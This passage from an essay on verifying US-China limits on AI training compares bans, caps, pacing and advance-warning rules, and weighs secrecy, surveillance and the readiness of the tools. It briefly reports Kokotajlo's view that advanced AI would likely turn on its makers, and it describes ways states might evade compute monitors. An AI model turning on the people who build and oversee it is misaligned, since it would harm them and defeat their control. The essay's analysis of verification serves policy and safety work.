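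The preparation times are harder to reconcile. Plan A's one or two years is much shorter than the five years in Harack and colleagues' comparison, and shorter than the three years Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need for a first proof of concept of their training checks. The estimates differ partly because simple devices are quicker to build than proofs of training, and Plan A could begin with the simple devices. Even so, two years leaves little time to find out how a hostile intelligence service would attack these devices.

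### A ban, a cap, a slower pace or a warning

An agreement's aim determines which tools it needs, as well as how accurate they have to be:

| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Nobody carried one out, even at a hidden site | Chip tracking, searches for hidden data centres, inspections, power and chip readings, interviews |
| Cap on the size of permitted runs | Each run stayed below the limit | The same tools, plus training logs, network taps and repeated samples |
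| Slower pace | Research on stronger models used no more than an agreed share of computing | Chip counts and audited job logs |
| Advance warning | The operator declared each large run before starting it | Advance reports, chip counts, tamper-evident logs and quick inspections |

A ban on training is the simplest kind of agreement to check at a known site. Any sign of training there is a violation, so the verifier doesn't need to know which model the operator was training or how many operations the training used. A government could make this easier still by disconnecting the chips and letting inspectors seal them. Finding hidden sites is harder, and a hidden data centre with 1% of the world's chips could defeat the purpose of the ban.

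A cap allows training below the limit, so detecting that training is happening does little to show whether a rival is complying. The verifier has to measure the size of each run and check where its starting weights came from. MIRI's agreement needs both checks because it bans large runs but permits smaller ones. Inspectors would also confirm that the smaller runs used only approved training methods.

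At a slower pace, larger errors can be acceptable, such as the 6% that Dean and Larsen expect from a careful audit. But the verifier would have to repeat the audit regularly, and both sides would need to agree on which research counts.

In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley, an AI professor at Canada's Western University, examines how advance warning could be combined with monitoring. Under his example agreement, the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but they could make the run as large as they liked. National laws would require developers and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip counts and ask for access if they didn't match.

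Hidden runs are as hard to find under this rule as under a cap, but states have less reason to hide them. A state that wants to train a huge model can declare it, so cheating gains it secrecy and surprise but no extra computing. The checks still have to be fast, because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a run only after the operator has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. At a site like Colossus 2, where a run can pass 10^25 FLOP in hours, only a declaration made before the run starts would leave time to respond.

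### Why better checks can make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that stronger checks can expose more secrets, which can make states less willing to accept them. His example is the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven nuclear test inspections a year. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not a scientist's calculation of how many visits would catch a secret test. The governments made these judgements knowing that inspections were also opportunities to spy.

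How much an inspector has to see depends partly on the technology. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and don't look like much else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside the plant to find out which, and may learn unrelated trade secrets there. A large AI data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but its uses are as hard to tell apart as a fermenter's, because the same chips might serve customers in the morning and analyse intelligence in the afternoon.

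Daley describes a loop that could follow:

- A state worries about spying and limits what inspectors can see.
- The other state is left with more doubt about whether its rival is complying.
- Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
- Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the original worry about spying worse.

AI could speed this up, since a state also has to consider what better software might learn from the stored data in ten years.

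Doubts about verification are also easy to exploit. During the test-ban debate, scientists knew that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Opponents of a computing agreement could similarly point to distributed training or better algorithms, and call any agreement unverifiable because someone can imagine a way round it. Harack and colleagues make similarly pessimistic assumptions, but use them to look for checks that would still work.

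The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to expect resistance to a cap, which would restrict much more than weapons. The objection is weaker against verification, since chips and factories are among the easier inputs to count, and against a warning rule, which leaves both states free to compete.

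### What can stay secret

Several designs in earlier sections try to provide assurance without giving up secrecy, and they protect the contents of a computation well. If a shared data centre releases only a pass or a fail for each of 300 repeated samples, the verifier receives at most 300 bits. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits.

Patterns are harder to hide, because a series of reports can show how often a developer runs large experiments or how many of its chips are out of order, even if each report contains a single number. A rival could combine this information with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when the next model is due. Less frequent reports would reveal less, but they would also make it harder to catch a run in time.

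Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability. Such a system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway comes close for one kind of data, because the operator can confirm that only fingerprints reach the verifier. Daley also cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state, and no design can limit what that state learns from its spies.

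So his argument doesn't hold for every improvement. Replacing an inspector who reads files with a device that compares fingerprints can give the verifier stronger evidence and expose less. His argument holds better for the total amount of monitoring, because an analyst can combine each new stream of data with the rest. Keeping the most sensitive work away from monitored sites also helps, as Harack and colleagues recommend. But every exempt military data centre is also a place to hide a training run, so they assume that a treaty may eventually have to cover those too.

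### Chip rules and surveillance

Several readers of Plan A objected to the monitoring itself, calling its chip rules "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander replies that similar rules for addictive medicines haven't created a surveillance state. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody would own one without knowing it. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year.

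Alexander wrote parts of Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations building the verification technology, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he admits that the plan has drawbacks. After 2030, it would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the production of ordinary computers and phones grew to about twice today's level, governments might also have to tax them or require designs that cannot train AI.

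His comparison with medicines is convincing for registration and inspection, but not for the part of the plan in which chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop their work at any time. Drug regulation doesn't let a foreign government close a pharmacy. Letting either country act alone also conflicts with the advice of Baker and colleagues, who advise caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce the rules and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

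The objection is much stronger against a long halt. MIRI's proposed agreement would monitor anyone with more than 16 H100s and keep track of researchers, and MIRI acknowledges that a government could abuse these powers. MIRI argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This may justify the risk to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt that will mostly see the added surveillance.

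If algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be powerful enough that the monitoring would tend to spread to them too. MIRI says that monitoring them would be morally undesirable and might not be possible. It presents the limits on research as a way to avoid having to try, though they would restrict what scientists may study.

### Why a leader might refuse

A state that expects to win the AI race has little reason to let a rival monitor its training runs. Daley's warning agreement works only if both sides think a small lead will not last. If the leader believes finishing first would give it a permanent advantage, advance warning mainly helps the country that is behind. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction, but an AI race with one lasting winner may offer no such basis for restraint.

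Fist and colleagues estimate that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that American companies have about ten times as much computing power. They think tighter export controls and better security could extend the lead to more than two years, which would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. A lead that long might also make the United States less interested in negotiating.

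Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* applies this problem to Plan A, which offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring devices can't settle that dispute, because the two sides would disagree about the terms even if each could see everything the other did.

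Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens whoever builds it. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. Superintelligence could also help a president or a company take power at home. A leader who believed this would have a reason to slow down even when winning, but one who expected to keep control of the technology would not. The disagreement about verification is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is.

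Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would let Washington begin with ordinary domestic audits, but if a law slowed only American companies, people would quickly ask what China was doing.

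He also thinks the treaty comparison is misleading. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact while Soviet spies tried to learn about the atomic bomb. Hundreds of officials on each side would settle problems as they came up. That would suit AI, where thresholds go out of date within a few years, but the wartime allies had a common enemy to keep them together.

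### How ready the tools are

Fist and colleagues judge that no AI verification technology is mature and that most of the promising ideas do not yet have a working prototype. They write that, even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. But the field is growing. About 40 people attended a workshop of several days on checking AI treaties, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, which Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 people attended a one-day meeting in May 2026, but that meeting covered evidence about AI systems in general, so many attendees may not work on treaties.

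Checks on inference will probably be ready before checks on training. A participant in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends starting with inference checks and auditing finished models until training checks are available. The participant also cites work the engineering firm Amodo Design published in June 2026 on algorithms for both kinds of check. Inference checks can also help track training runs. If an operator can prove that its chips spent nearly all their time answering customers, it has shown that they had little time left for training.

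Demand for such tools has grown faster than supply. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies called on governments to manage the speed of frontier development. Fist and colleagues, whose recommendations respond to the letter, agree that AI is progressing rapidly towards automating AI research, but they are less sure how dangerous this is. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments that can't tell dangerous work from harmless work may have to stop both.

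Their recommendations for the United States would move the field from papers to hardware:

- A consortium of government, companies and philanthropists would set goals, fund engineers and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify.
- Engineers would get test equipment that they are free to tamper with and break. A single rack of current AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.
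- The defence research agency DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science.

The most useful proposal may be a contest in which teams make mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching each other. In most published tests, the same researchers design both the disguise and the detector, so outside attackers would give better evidence. But each cluster would use less than a megawatt, the power needed for about 690 H100s, and success at that size wouldn't prove the tools work on a run with tens of thousands of chips.

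Fist and colleagues compare the DARPA programme to Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. War on the Rocks adds the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that tested ways of detecting nuclear explosions for two decades before its work became part of a treaty. Scientists from rival countries can evidently agree on what instruments can detect before their governments agree on a treaty. Daley doubts there is time for two decades of such work on AI, and suggests short rounds of parallel or unofficial tests.

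American and Chinese experts already have an unofficial channel for discussing AI and security. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. This work is slow, but two states need to agree on the definition of a training run before they can verify a limit on training runs.

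There is no clear public sign that official talks between the two governments have taken up verification. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would work on safety at home, so neither would need to inspect its rival's data centres.

If a crisis pushed the two governments into a deal before the devices were ready, Fist and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. But Harack and colleagues think spying and satellites reveal little about what chips are computing. An early agreement would therefore have to be simple enough to check by counting chips, visiting buildings and sealing racks. It would be easier to check a halt this way than a carefully measured slowdown.
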